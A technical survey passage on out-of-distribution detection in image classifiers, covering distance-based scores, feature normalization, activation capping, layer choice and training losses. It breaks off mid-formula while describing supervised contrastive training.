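The results suggest that distances do best on far-OOD data for convolutional networks, and on both near-OOD and far-OOD data for most transformers trained on ImageNet-1k labels. One explanation is that the logits discard directions in which unfamiliar inputs stand out. This fits the neighbor score's large advantage on Textures with the ResNet-50, which has about twice as many features as ImageNet has classes. It fits the transformers less well, because distances lead more consistently there even though a ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, so its logits need not discard any direction. The logits could still give some directions too little weight.

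If the near-far explanation of the dispute over directions is right, distances should also have little advantage on near-OOD data. The ResNet-50 results fit this, since RMD raised near-OOD AUROC from MD's 55.4% to 77.0%, about level with MSP. The transformer results don't, since MD beat MSP by 14 points on NINCO.

The transformers may have poor logits. MD's lead over the maximum logit was about 5 points on each of the three plain Vision Transformers in the twelve-network table and between 10 and 29 points on the other nine networks. On one version of DeiT3, a transformer with a different training recipe, the maximum logit accepted 86% of NINCO images, while MSP accepted 65% and MD 43%. This explanation could be tested with little compute by keeping such a network's features fixed and retraining only its final linear layer with plain cross-entropy, which would leave the distances unchanged.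 If the maximum logit then caught up with MD, the original linear layer would explain the gap, and if it did not, the features themselves would be better suited to distance scores.

A poor Gaussian fit could explain why MD failed on the ResNet-50 when the neighbor score did not. The tables don't isolate this effect, because the neighbor score also normalizes the features and MD does not. Running both distances with and without normalization would separate the two effects. On the twelve transformers, normalization lowered MD's average FPR95 only slightly, from 37.2% to 36.0%.

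Training a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k several times each, with the same image augmentation and schedule, would test whether architecture causes the reversal between plants and textures. If the reversal remained, architecture would be the likely cause; otherwise, the training recipe would be. The Textures images that show ImageNet classes would also be a useful test set, because a detector that rejects most of them is reacting to how the photographs look.

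## The length of the feature vector: normalization and activation truncation

The neighbor score in the comparisons above divides every feature vector by its length, while the standard Mahalanobis score does not. This step, called L2 normalization, can change the results more than switching from one distance to the other. A feature vector's direction depends on the proportions between its features, while its length, or feature norm ‖z‖, depends on how strongly the network responds to the input overall.

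### Why a short vector can look familiar

For two feature vectors a and b at an angle θ, the squared distance is

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos θ

At a fixed angle, doubling the lengths of two feature vectors doubles the distance between them. For example, two ID vectors of length 20 that point 25° apart are separated by a distance of 8.66, but an OOD vector of length 5 that points 60° away from an ID vector of length 8 is only √(25 + 64 − 40) = 7.0 from it. By raw distance, the OOD input therefore seems more familiar, although its direction is much less familiar. After normalization, the distances are 0.43 and 1.0, so the ID input is correctly ranked as more familiar.

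*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* evaluates the neighbor score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together. Normalization lowered the score's average FPR95 by 61 points, to 38.5%. The raw distance must therefore have accepted about 99.5% of the OOD images, more than the 95% that random scores would accept. In the paper's plots, the ID images have longer feature vectors than the OOD images, which makes the raw distances between ID images large.

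Training with the standard loss also tends to lengthen ID vectors. Doubling z doubles every logit, if we ignore the offsets. Cat, dog and horse logits of 4, 2 and 1 then become 8, 4 and 2, and the probability of "cat" rises from 84% to 98%. This lowers the loss when the label is "cat", so training tends to strengthen the network's responses to the training images. An unfamiliar image that contains few of the learned features would get a weaker response.

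However, ID vectors are not always longer than OOD vectors. Müller and Hein compared lengths across ImageNet networks and found that OOD photographs from NINCO often had longer vectors than ImageNet photographs, with and without pretraining on more data. Noise and other artificial images tended to have short vectors. Müller and Hein think the earlier finding that OOD vectors are shorter came mostly from simple networks and very long training.

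### How varying lengths spoil the Gaussian fit

Müller and Hein prove that if the features of a class followed a Gaussian in many dimensions, their squared length would stay close to its average, which is ‖μ‖² + Σ_i λ_i for a class with mean μ and variances λ_i along the eigenvectors. Their expression for the variance of the squared length simplifies to Σ_i (2λ_i² + 4μ_i²λ_i), where μ_i is the mean along direction i. With 1,024 features that each have mean 1 and variance 1, the squared length averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so the length is about 45 and typically varies by only 2%.

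In SwinV2-B, the accurate transformer on which the Mahalanobis score had done badly, vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians had nearly constant lengths within each class. The real training vectors varied widely in length, both within classes and between class averages.

A tied covariance is too strict around widely spread classes and too lenient around compact ones. If two classes have the same spread of angles but one has vectors twice as long, its variances are four times as large, and the detector rejects many of its ordinary images.

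Normalizing every vector before computing the means and the covariance removes these differences in length. Müller and Hein call the resulting score Mahalanobis++. They used quantile plots to test whether normalization makes the features fit a Gaussian better. For each direction they plotted in feature space, they subtracted the class means from the training features, divided by the standard deviation, and plotted the sorted values against those of a standard normal distribution, so that Gaussian data would give a straight diagonal line. The raw features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3 bent far from the line at the ends because of their heavy tails. The normalized features lay closer to it in all the plotted directions.

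Normalization also made the class variances more alike. The average squared relative deviation from the tied variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the images that SwinV2-B's raw score rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and those its normalized score rejected came from 728. Rejecting the same number at random would affect roughly 900 classes, so normalization removed only part of the bias against certain classes.

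Length also affected the score directly. On SwinV2-B, longer vectors got larger Mahalanobis distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the OOD images, from NINCO, by a constant and left the ID vectors unchanged. The detector caught every OOD image when their vectors were doubled in length and none when they were halved. It also caught none when the constant was zero, which gave every OOD image the same all-zero vector.

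The origin can count as familiar because ID images are also far from their class means when there are many features. The squared distance from the origin to class c is μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c, and the origin counts as familiar if this is below the threshold for at least one class. With 1,024 features, the threshold is about 1,100 if the Gaussian model holds, and heavy tails push it higher.

Black or single-color images produce weak activations, so their feature vectors lie near the origin. This explains why the raw Mahalanobis score fails some of the 17 "unit tests" of Bitterwolf and colleagues, a result that had puzzled them. The tests consist of simple artificial images that any detector should reject. If an FPR95 of 10% or more counts as a failure, the raw score failed 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a transformer pretrained with CLIP. Mahalanobis++ passed all 17 on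 all three networks.

### Mahalanobis++ on 44 networks

Müller and Hein ran both versions on 44 ImageNet networks and averaged FPR95 over five OOD datasets. Normalization helped on 41 of the networks and lowered the average from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. A large ConvNeXtV2 had the lowest FPR95 on NINCO, 18.4% with normalization and 34.6% without. Normalization improved the relative Mahalanobis score less, from 41.8% to 38.9%, probably because subtracting the marginal distance already cancels some of the variation in length.

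The averages hide some variation. The table gives FPR95 for four of the networks, separately for the near-OOD and far-OOD groups. Augreg is a training recipe with carefully tuned image augmentation and regularization.

| Network | Near-OOD, raw | Near-OOD, normalized | Far-OOD, raw | Far-OOD, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 69.8% | 46.7% | 22.7% | 13.3% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 44.6% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
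| ResNet-50, contrastive loss | 98.2% | 71.3% | 93.7% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 75.5% | 65.4% | 32.2% | 43.0% |

The contrastive ResNet-50 gained the most from normalization, which is consistent with the 61-point gain of the neighbor score on the same kind of network. The ViT got slightly worse. Its feature vectors already varied little in length and its class variances already matched the tied variance, so normalization had nothing to correct. A second ViT-B/16, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with a different learning rate and augmentation, had feature vectors of widely varying length. Normalization lowered its average FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%.

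The neighbor score beat the Mahalanobis score on some networks, and for these mostly recent networks the reason seems to be normalization more than freedom from the Gaussian assumption. If that freedom were the neighbor score's main advantage, it should stay ahead when both scores use normalized features. On the 44 networks, however, Mahalanobis++ did better, averaging 34.9% against 48.9% for the neighbor score.

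Detectors now commonly start from normalized features. *MM++* (2026), for example, normalizes the features of every layer it uses before fitting the Gaussians. One drawback of normalization is that distances can no longer grow without limit as an input is scaled up.

### Dividing by only part of the length

Normalization need not be all or nothing. Janiak and colleagues divide by a power of the length:

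φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

Dividing z by ‖z‖^β changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β) and leaves its direction unchanged. With β = 0 the vector stays the same, and with β = 1 it has length 1. If two vectors have lengths 10 and 20, the longer one is twice as long as the other at β = 0, 1.41 times as long at β = 0.5, and four times as long at β = −1. At β = 2 it becomes the shorter of the two.

They choose β without OOD data. For each value from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, they compute two properties of the ID features. The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality m, which estimates how many directions the data spread into around a typical point, based on the distances to its 50 nearest neighbors. The second is the slope s of a line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, sorted by size. A steep slope means a few directions hold most of the variance. Across networks, those with a low product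 m·|s| tended to detect OOD data well. Within one network, the product usually has a turning point inside the range of β, and they choose the β at the most pronounced one.

Across the twelve transformers compared earlier, the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 was 37.2% without normalization, 36.0% with full normalization, and 35.3% with the selected β. Full normalization raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and from 25.3% to 28.2% on a larger version of it. With the selected β, FPR95 on the same two networks was 35.8% and 25.3%. The selected β beat both no normalization and full normalization on seven of the twelve networks.

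The evidence supports adapting the normalization to the network, but the gain over always normalizing is only 0.7 points on average, and most of it comes from the two ViTs that full normalization harms. The rule is also somewhat arbitrary, because its turning point is a maximum for most networks and a minimum for some ViTs, even though a low product is the sign of good detection when comparing networks. Müller and Hein's results give some support for a simpler check, which would be to normalize only when the lengths vary more than expected under the fitted Gaussians.

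Full normalization can make scores computed from the logits much worse at detection. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divided the feature vector by a power of its length before the final linear layer. On CIFAR-10, normalization improved every score they tried, and full normalization lowered the FPR95 of MSP from 37.2% to 27.8%. On ImageNet-200, full normalization lowered the FPR95 of MSP from 43.2% to 40.4% but raised the FPR95 of the energy score from 45.0% to 88.0%. Partial normalization left the energy score's FPR95 almost unchanged at 44.8%.

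The difference between MSP and energy probably comes from the size of the logits. A feature vector of length 1 gives small logits, and when all K logits are small,

log Σ_j exp(logit_j) ≈ log K + the average logit

so energy no longer tracks the top logit. The average logit often has similar values for ID and OOD inputs, as work on the shape of the logits had found. MSP keeps working because it still depends on the gap between the top logit and the average. This doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 is spared, although with ten classes a single large logit can still dominate the sum more easily than with 200.

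### Capping the activations

A feature vector can also be unusual because a few of its features are very large. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) plotted the average activation of each unit in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet images but varied much more for iNaturalist plants, with sharp peaks at a few units. Scenes, textures and Gaussian noise gave patterns similar to those for the plants.

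ReAct, short for rectified activations, caps every feature at a ceiling c before the network computes the logits:

z̄_i = min(z_i, c)

Suppose an ID input has the feature vector (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8), an OOD input has (0.2, 0.1, 6.0, 0.3), and a class's weights are all 1. The class logits are 3.4 and 6.6, so the OOD input looks more familiar. Truncating activations at 1 reduces the 6.0 to 1, which lowers the OOD logit to 1.6. The ID logit stays at 3.4 because none of the ID activations exceed 1.

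The ceiling is a percentile of the activations on ID data. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise as stand-ins for OOD data, and the best value was the 90th, meaning that 10% of ID activations lie above the ceiling. For the energy score on the ResNet-50, the average over four OOD datasets was:

| Percentile | Ceiling | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
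| No ceiling | – | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

A ceiling that is too low also clips the activations the network uses to recognize ID images, which lowers classification accuracy. The system can avoid this loss by using the capped features for detection and the original ones to predict the label.

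Sun and colleagues also prove that, if activations follow a Gaussian with its negative values set to zero, the cap lowers the average activation more for OOD than for ID inputs when the OOD activations are more skewed towards high values. This result explains why the cap helps once the spikes exist, but not where they come from. One plausible source is batch normalization, which rescales each unit using averages and variances collected on the training data. When an unfamiliar image has different statistics, this fixed rescaling can leave some units far above their usual range. The spikes are specific to late layers. In early layers, which respond to edges and simple patterns, ID and OOD activations looked much more alike.

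### Does capping help distances?

ReAct was designed for scores that use the logits, and Sun and colleagues expected it to suit the Mahalanobis score less well. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* reports that capping activations improved the neighbor score on the contrastive ImageNet ResNet-50, lowering average FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45% and raising AUROC from 90.91% to 93.76%.

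The usual explanation, that capping removes the spikes of OOD inputs, doesn't fully account for this. A spike found only in the OOD vector makes its direction unusual, which a normalized distance should detect. In the example above, capping brings the OOD input closer, reducing the normalized distance between the two vectors from 0.92 to 0.68.

Capping helps when ID and OOD vectors have large values in the same feature. Suppose a training vector is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 5), a new ID vector is (0.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 2) and an OOD vector is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 5). The last feature dominates all three directions, so after normalization the OOD input is closer to the training vector than the ID input is, at distances of 0.29 and 0.31. If activations are capped at 1 before normalization, the OOD distance rises to 0.96 and the ID distance falls to 0.09, because the other four features have more influence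 on the direction. The improvement on the contrastive ResNet-50 suggests that ID and OOD images often shared large activations in that network. Comparing which units exceed the ceiling on ID and on OOD images would test this.

### ASH, SCALE and what they can change

Two methods from 2023 do more than cap the activations. ASH (activation shaping) sets most of an input's activations to zero, keeping only the largest, and then simplifies or enlarges those that remain. One version multiplies them by exp(Q/Q_top), where Q is the sum of all the activations and Q_top is the sum of the ones it keeps. SCALE multiplies the whole vector by this factor without setting any activations to zero.

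The factor is larger when the activations are spread evenly than when a few units hold most of the total. In the first ReAct example, using the top two of the four activations in the denominator gives the ID vector a factor of exp(3.4/1.8) = 6.6 and the spiked OOD vector a factor of exp(6.6/6.3) = 2.9. The ID logit rises from 3.4 to 22.5, and the OOD logit rises from 6.6 to 18.8. SCALE thus uses the same difference between ID and OOD activations as ReAct, without truncating any activations.

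SCALE multiplies each feature vector by a single positive number, which normalization divides out again, so it has no effect on scores that use normalized vectors, such as the neighbor score and Mahalanobis++. It may harm a raw Mahalanobis score by lengthening ID vectors the most. ASH changes the vector's direction, so it can affect normalized distances, but its large gains have been in scores that use the logits.

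Those gains also depend on the network. ASH was among the best detectors for ImageNet in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but its average FPR95 on the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested was 90.7%, close to the 95% of random guessing. On the contrastive ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 40.6%, the lowest of all the scores they tested. Many of the 44 networks are transformers, whose features can be negative, and ASH may discard much of what those features contain when it drops the smallest values.

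ReAct has a similar problem. Across the 44 networks, it lowered the average FPR95 of energy only from 53.0% to 51.0%. On three ResNets with ordinary training, it raised the FPR95 of energy from between 82% and 96% to more than 99%. One of them was a ResNet-50, the architecture on which ReAct had its best result, but with newer weights that had an ImageNet accuracy of 80.9% instead of 75.1%.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies activation shaping to the Mahalanobis scores. It sorts an input's activations by size and aligns them with the average sorted activations of ID data. This equalizes the distribution of values within each vector, whereas L2 normalization equalizes only the vector's length. The paper reports that the method consistently beat L2 normalization for both the Mahalanobis and the relative Mahalanobis score, but so far this result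 rests on the paper's own experiments.

### When the length is evidence

If unfamiliar images often have shorter or longer vectors than ID images, normalization discards information that could help detect them. Müller and Hein's results on ordinary ResNets support this objection. Normalization raised the FPR95 of the relative Mahalanobis score on the far-OOD group by 14 to 23 points for a ResNet-50, a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152, and lowered it slightly on the near-OOD group for all three. For these networks, vector length apparently helped the detector reject images of a clearly different kind.

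Park and colleagues found the same for their own score, which measures how sharply the energy function curves around an input's feature vector. On ImageNet-200, the average ID and OOD scores differed by 1.61 standard deviations without normalization, 1.69 with partial normalization and 0.52 with full normalization. The best exponent was close to 1 for CIFAR and about 0.2 for ImageNet.

Some detectors use the direction and length of the feature vector separately. *MahaVar* describes one by Liu and Qin that measures the angle between a centered feature vector and the weights of the predicted class and adds a filter based on the vector's length. Other scores use only the length and treat short vectors as unfamiliar. They work when ID vectors are reliably longer, but they would rate the many NINCO photographs with long vectors as especially familiar.

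A detector can instead test whether the length is unusually short or long for the predicted class. Suppose the logarithm of the length has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a class whose typical length is 20. A vector of length 15 is then 2.9 standard deviations too short. Adding the square of this, 8.3, to a squared Mahalanobis distance would change little, because with 1,024 features that distance already varies by about 45 between ordinary ID images. The length term would need its own weight, which is difficult to choose without OOD data.

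### Training with normalized features

The length becomes more useful if the network is trained with normalized features. The classifier then receives only the direction of each feature vector during training, so lengthening a vector no longer lowers the loss. At test time, the detector uses the vector's length before normalization as the score. Müller and Hein list several works from 2020 to 2024 that take this approach. Since training no longer rewards long vectors, the length may depend mainly on how much of the learned content an image contains, in which case unfamiliar images should have short vectors.

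Other methods normalize feature vectors during training and measure distances between the normalized vectors at test time. Haas, Yolland and Rabus found in 2023 that this improved results on the benchmark for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a method that fits Gaussians to the features of a spectrally normalized network. They suspect that normalization causes neural collapse earlier in training.

Feature length can also be trained directly. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the background regions of ID images as stand-ins for unfamiliar content, and fine-tunes a pretrained classifier to keep their feature vectors below a set length. The fine-tuned network also gave much shorter vectors to real OOD images, although it was not trained on any. Length-based scores need OOD inputs to have shorter vectors than ID inputs, but Müller and Hein often found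 the reverse in networks without special training. Such methods require retraining, which is rarely practical for the large pretrained networks on which post-hoc detectors are most useful.

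## Which layer to measure distances in

Most of the detectors above measure distance in the penultimate layer, but one could fit Gaussians or search for neighbors in the activations of any layer. The usual argument for the penultimate layer is that training it to represent the classes places images of one class close together, so an input far from all the classes probably belongs to none of them. The argument for earlier layers is that they still contain information about texture and style, which later layers discard.

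A network cannot gain information about its input from one layer to the next. If two images produce identical activations at the end of one block (a group of consecutive layers), they produce identical activations in every later block. An early block therefore contains at least as much information for telling ID from OOD images as the penultimate layer does. The raw pixels contain at least as much as any layer, but distances between them are a poor guide to content, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes most of the pixels. The best layer depends on both how much information it contains and how much of that information a distance can use.

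### The 2018 layer ensemble

Lee and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis score at the end of each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. On LSUN scenes, Tiny-ImageNet and adversarial images, earlier blocks often had a higher AUROC than the last one. Part of the reason may be that early layers detect the resizing artifacts in some versions of LSUN and Tiny-ImageNet.

Lee and colleagues then combined the blocks:

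1. At the end of each block, they average every channel over the image. A channel is a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. A block with 256 channels on an 8 by 8 grid gives 256 features instead of 16,384, at the cost of discarding where each pattern occurred.
2. They fit class means and a tied covariance to these features, separately for each block.
3. For a new input, they compute each block's score M_ℓ, which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean.
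4. They add up the scores with a weight for each block, Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ.

Logistic regression on the block scores of some ID and some OOD images finds the weights that best predict which images are ID. A block whose score doesn't help gets a weight near zero.

### ODIN and input perturbation

Their other addition changes the input image slightly before scoring it, an idea from ODIN, the softmax score of Liang and colleagues. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of ODIN. One needs only the logits and divides them by a temperature T before the softmax. The other also needs the network's gradients, and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the top probability.

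Temperature scaling can't fix the overconfidence on magnified inputs, but it does change how ordinary inputs rank. For K classes and a large T, the top probability is approximately

1/K + (top logit − average logit) / (K · T)

so ranking inputs by it is nearly the same as ranking them by how far the top logit stands above the average. With logits of 4, 2 and 1 and T = 1,000, the top probability is 0.3339, barely above one third, but a detector needs only the order of the scores. LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and the others, gives the same order in this limit.

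Lee and colleagues perturb the image to reduce its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class ĉ:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇_x MD_ĉ(x))

Every pixel value moves by ε, up or down. For a small ε, the new distance is approximately

MD_ĉ(x̂) ≈ MD_ĉ(x) − ε · Σ_i |∂MD_ĉ/∂x_i|

The perturbed score combines the distance with its sensitivity to the pixels. Suppose an ID and an OOD image both have a squared distance of 600, and their sensitivities, summed over pixels, are 100,000 and 20,000 respectively. With ε = 0.001, the distances become 500 and 580, so the detector can separate the images. If the OOD image had the larger sensitivity, the perturbation would wrongly give it the smaller distance. The formula doesn't determine which case will occur, so ε has to be chosen from data.

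Perturbation also takes more computation because each block needs its own gradient computation and another pass through the network.

### Where the 2018 result came from

The table breaks down the gains on the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. The true-negative rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects at the usual threshold, which equals 100% minus FPR95.

| Score | True-negative rate | AUROC |
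|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| Mahalanobis with layer ensemble | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

Replacing MSP with the last-layer distance raised the true-negative rate by 22 points, and the two additions together raised it by another 42. Either addition alone gave all but 4 to 5 of those 42 points.

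ODIN already includes a perturbation, so the closest comparison between the two approaches is ODIN against the perturbed last-layer distance. The distance beats ODIN by 5.7 points, much less than the 64-point gap between MSP and the full detector.

### Setting the weights without OOD examples

Tuning the weights and ε requires examples of the inputs the detector is supposed to detect, and the best results of Lee and colleagues relied on such examples. A detector tuned on images of house numbers and then tested on other images of house numbers has an advantage it would not have in use.

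They anticipated this objection and repeated the tuning without OOD images. In their place they used ID images altered by the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. For the ResNet-34, the true-negative rates were:

| ID data | OOD data | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on altered ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
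| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

When tuned on altered images instead of real OOD images, the detector performed almost as well on two of the CIFAR-10 pairs but much worse on CIFAR-100. It still beat MSP on all six pairs. Lee and colleagues wrote that this version outperformed ODIN tuned on real OOD images, but their own results contradict this for SVHN on three of the four CIFAR networks. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, for example, ODIN reached 62.7%. Slightly altered photographs of animals and vehicles are probably a poor guide to which blocks respond to SVHN's house numbers.

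Gomes and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own layer-wise score, which replaces the Mahalanobis distance with a geometric distance between Gaussian distributions. Its average true-negative rate was 11.2 points higher than that of Lee and colleagues' score when both were tuned on OOD images, but only 2.5 points higher when both were tuned on adversarial images.

The ensemble also did badly in a later benchmark. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) lists its results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, on the same near-OOD and far-OOD groups that Zhang and colleagues use. The ensemble's AUROC was 60.4% on near-OOD data and 73.9% on far-OOD data, while Zhang and colleagues got 84.2% and 89.7% with the last layer alone. It reached 99.2% on handwritten digits, 77.4% on SVHN (compared with 99.1% in 2018) and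 52.5% on Textures, which is close to chance. The network and the tuning both differ from those of 2018, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the weights.

Weighting all layers equally avoids the problem. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) fits one Gaussian per block, ignoring the classes, and averages the squared distances. For a ViT-B/16, it uses all 12 transformer blocks and the final normalization layer. It reports that intermediate features improved the distance signal in deeper networks. However, it uses the signal to reduce a classifier's confidence on corrupted images and measures how well that confidence matches accuracy, which is a different task from detecting new classes.

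Averaging squared distances across layers doesn't always give the layers equal influence, because typical squared distances grow with the number of features. All 13 layers of the ViT-B/16 have 768 features, so they count equally. The four stages of a ResNet-152 have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so with one feature per channel, the last stage would contribute 53% of the typical total and the first 7%. Subtracting each layer's mean ID distance and dividing by the standard deviation of its ID distances would correct this using ID data alone.

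Whether averaging scores across layers helps depends on how the signal is spread over them. Suppose 13 layers have scores with the same amount of independent noise. If OOD inputs are shifted by four standard deviations in one layer and not at all in the other twelve, that layer alone has an AUROC of 99.8% and the average has 78%. If they are shifted by one standard deviation in every layer, any single layer has 76% and the average has 99.5%. Real layers are not independent, because each one computes its output from the one before, so the gain in the second case would be smaller.

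### Intermediate layers in recent experiments

Guglielmo and Masana applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer of their ResNet-18, as if they were logits. When they used the OOD data to select the best hidden layer, its AUROC was 90.3% on near-OOD data and 96.0% on far-OOD data, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% for the energy of the logits. The hidden-layer figures are an upper bound, since a deployed detector can't select its layer this way. In some layers, OOD inputs had lower energy than ID inputs, and the experiment also used the OOD data to decide whether high or low energy counted as unfamiliar.

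To avoid selecting layers, they then collected the energies of all layers into one short vector and measured distances between these vectors. With neighbor distances, the AUROC was 85.1% on near-OOD and 89.0% on far-OOD data, both worse than the logits alone. Mahalanobis distances beat the logits on SVHN (94.3% against 91.8%) and Textures (93.3% against 89.5%), but their AUROC was only 66.0% on CIFAR-100 and 63.7% on Places.

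Ray tested a smaller combination on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, joining the features of the second and fourth stages into one vector before fitting the Gaussians. For networks trained with the same loss, the average AUROC was 93.7% with both stages and 92.7% with the fourth alone, a difference about the size of the variation between Ray's training runs. The paper also reports a larger gap, 94.8% against 92.7%, but that comparison changes both the loss and the layers.

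Adding the earlier stage raised the AUROC from 89.9% to 91.6% on SVHN and from 98.6% to 99.8% on noise, but left CIFAR-100 unchanged at about 89.6%. This would be expected if the earlier stage adds information about texture, while CIFAR-100 requires recognizing new kinds of object. Ray's final scoring step was trained with other SVHN images, but a version trained only on noise did just as well on SVHN, so that training probably doesn't explain the gain.

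There is less reason to use an earlier layer in vision transformers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared layers in seven types of pretrained network, mostly transformers, with ImageNet as ID data. In most of them, the final layer was the best single layer. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped CLIP models most and made little difference to transformers trained on class labels. The label-trained models had more similar layers, which fits the averaging example above, since averaging similar layers adds little.

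These scores are confidences, computed by passing each hidden layer's features through the output layer that the network learned for its final features. A hidden layer can therefore perform badly because the output layer doesn't suit it, even if its features separate ID from OOD images well. A Gaussian fitted to the hidden layer itself would avoid this problem, so the results don't rule out intermediate layers for distance detectors.

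Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the layers without OOD data. For each combination of layers, they make a histogram of the averaged scores of ID images, then pick the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning its scores are the most concentrated. Low entropy isn't sufficient, because a score that gave every image the same value would have the lowest possible entropy and detect nothing. The method still worked fairly well. For a CLIP ViT-B/16, average FPR95 fell from 42.3% to 30.7%. Most of the gain came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, while on the scenes in SUN it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The best combinations also differed between ID datasets.

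Classification results in *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) suggest why the ID data matter for detection. The study trained linear classifiers on the intermediate features of pretrained vision transformers. Deeper layers did worse mainly when the new data differed from the pretraining data. When the difference was large, the best features within a block came from inside the feedforward network, which processes each image patch separately. When it was small, they came from the normalized output of self-attention, which exchanges information between patches. If the same holds for distances, a detector for medical scans built on a network pretrained on everyday photographs might need an earlier layer than a detector for ImageNet.

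### Measuring too late

Contrastive training adds a projection head after the penultimate layer. In a ResNet-50, the head reduces the 2,048 penultimate features to 128 numbers, and the contrastive loss is computed on those. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* compared neighbor distances in both layers on ImageNet, and the penultimate layer worked better on all the OOD test sets. The paper suggests that the penultimate layer preserves more information because the head has far fewer dimensions.

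Another possible reason is that the loss directly trains the head to give similar outputs for images of the same class, which can remove information about how those images differ. Training the same network with a head of 2,048 outputs would help to separate the explanations. If distances in the head's output then worked as well as those in the penultimate layer, the head's original size would be the likely cause.

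### Can the kind of shift predict the best layer?

In convolutional networks, the kind of shift seems to roughly predict which layers work best. On average, the best layers for detecting new classes in Guglielmo and Masana's ResNet-18 were late, while early layers were good candidates for detecting corruptions such as blur and noise. Ray's results on SVHN and CIFAR-100 fit this pattern. But Guglielmo and Masana found no layer that was best for all OOD data and no simple rule for choosing one. In the transformers, the useful combinations of layers also depended on the model and the ID data.

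Even a reliable rule for choosing a layer would be hard to apply, because the operator of a detector usually doesn't know which shift will come. One option is to run one detector on an early block and another on the penultimate layer, and to reject an input if either flags it. If each accepts 97.5% of ID inputs, together they accept at least 95%, and the thresholds can be set without OOD data. The early detector would also flag blurred photographs of familiar classes, but the operator could see which detector flagged the input.

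A direct test could reuse the held-out CIFAR-100 classes and blurred images suggested above for comparing directions in feature space, and add a third test group that combines new classes with altered style. It would train a ResNet and a Vision Transformer several times each, then compute the Mahalanobis and neighbor scores at the end of every block, with the same averaging and normalization throughout. It would use half of the held-out classes and alterations to choose a rule, such as "second block for style, last block for new classes", and the other half to test it. It would compare the rule with the penultimate layer and with the best layer chosen in hindsight. If the rule closed most of the gap between those two layers in both architectures, the kind of shift would predict which layer to use. If it worked only in the architecture it came from, each network would need its own rule.

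## How the training loss changes the result

Most of the networks compared so far were trained to classify with the cross-entropy loss. Training with a different loss changes where the feature vectors lie, and therefore the distances a detector measures.

### Cross-entropy and supervised contrastive training

For one training image, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_c, where p_c is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss depends on the feature vector only through the differences between the logits. In the cat, dog and horse classifier, the third feature has weight zero, so two cat images with third features of 0 and 50 can have the same loss, and training on this loss does nothing to bring those two values closer.

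The supervised contrastive loss compares images with each other. Each training step takes a batch of images and makes two randomly altered copies of each. A projection head after the penultimate layer turns every copy into a short vector u of length 1. For copy i, the loss is

L_i = −log [ mean_same exp(u_i · u_k / τ) / Σ_all exp(u_i · u_k / τ) ]

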